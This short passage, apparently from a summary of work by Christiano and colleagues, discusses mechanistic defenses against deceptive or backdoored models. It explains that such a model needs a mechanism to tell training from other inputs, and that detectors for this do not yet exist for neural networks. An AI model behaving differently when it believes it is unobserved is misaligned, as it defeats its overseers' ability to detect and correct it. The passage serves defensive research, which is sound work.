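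Christiano and colleagues expect more from mechanistic defenses, like the one that checks the depth of a leaf in a decision tree. A deceptive model needs some mechanism for deciding whether it is in training, and that mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. A detector that recognized the mechanism would work whether someone had planted it or gradient descent had produced it. So far they have few examples of such defenses, and none for neural networks.

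Analysts of a deceptive model would have one advantage over the bank, because the developer has the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the weights. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the analyst more of this information, to find out whether that makes defense computationally feasible.
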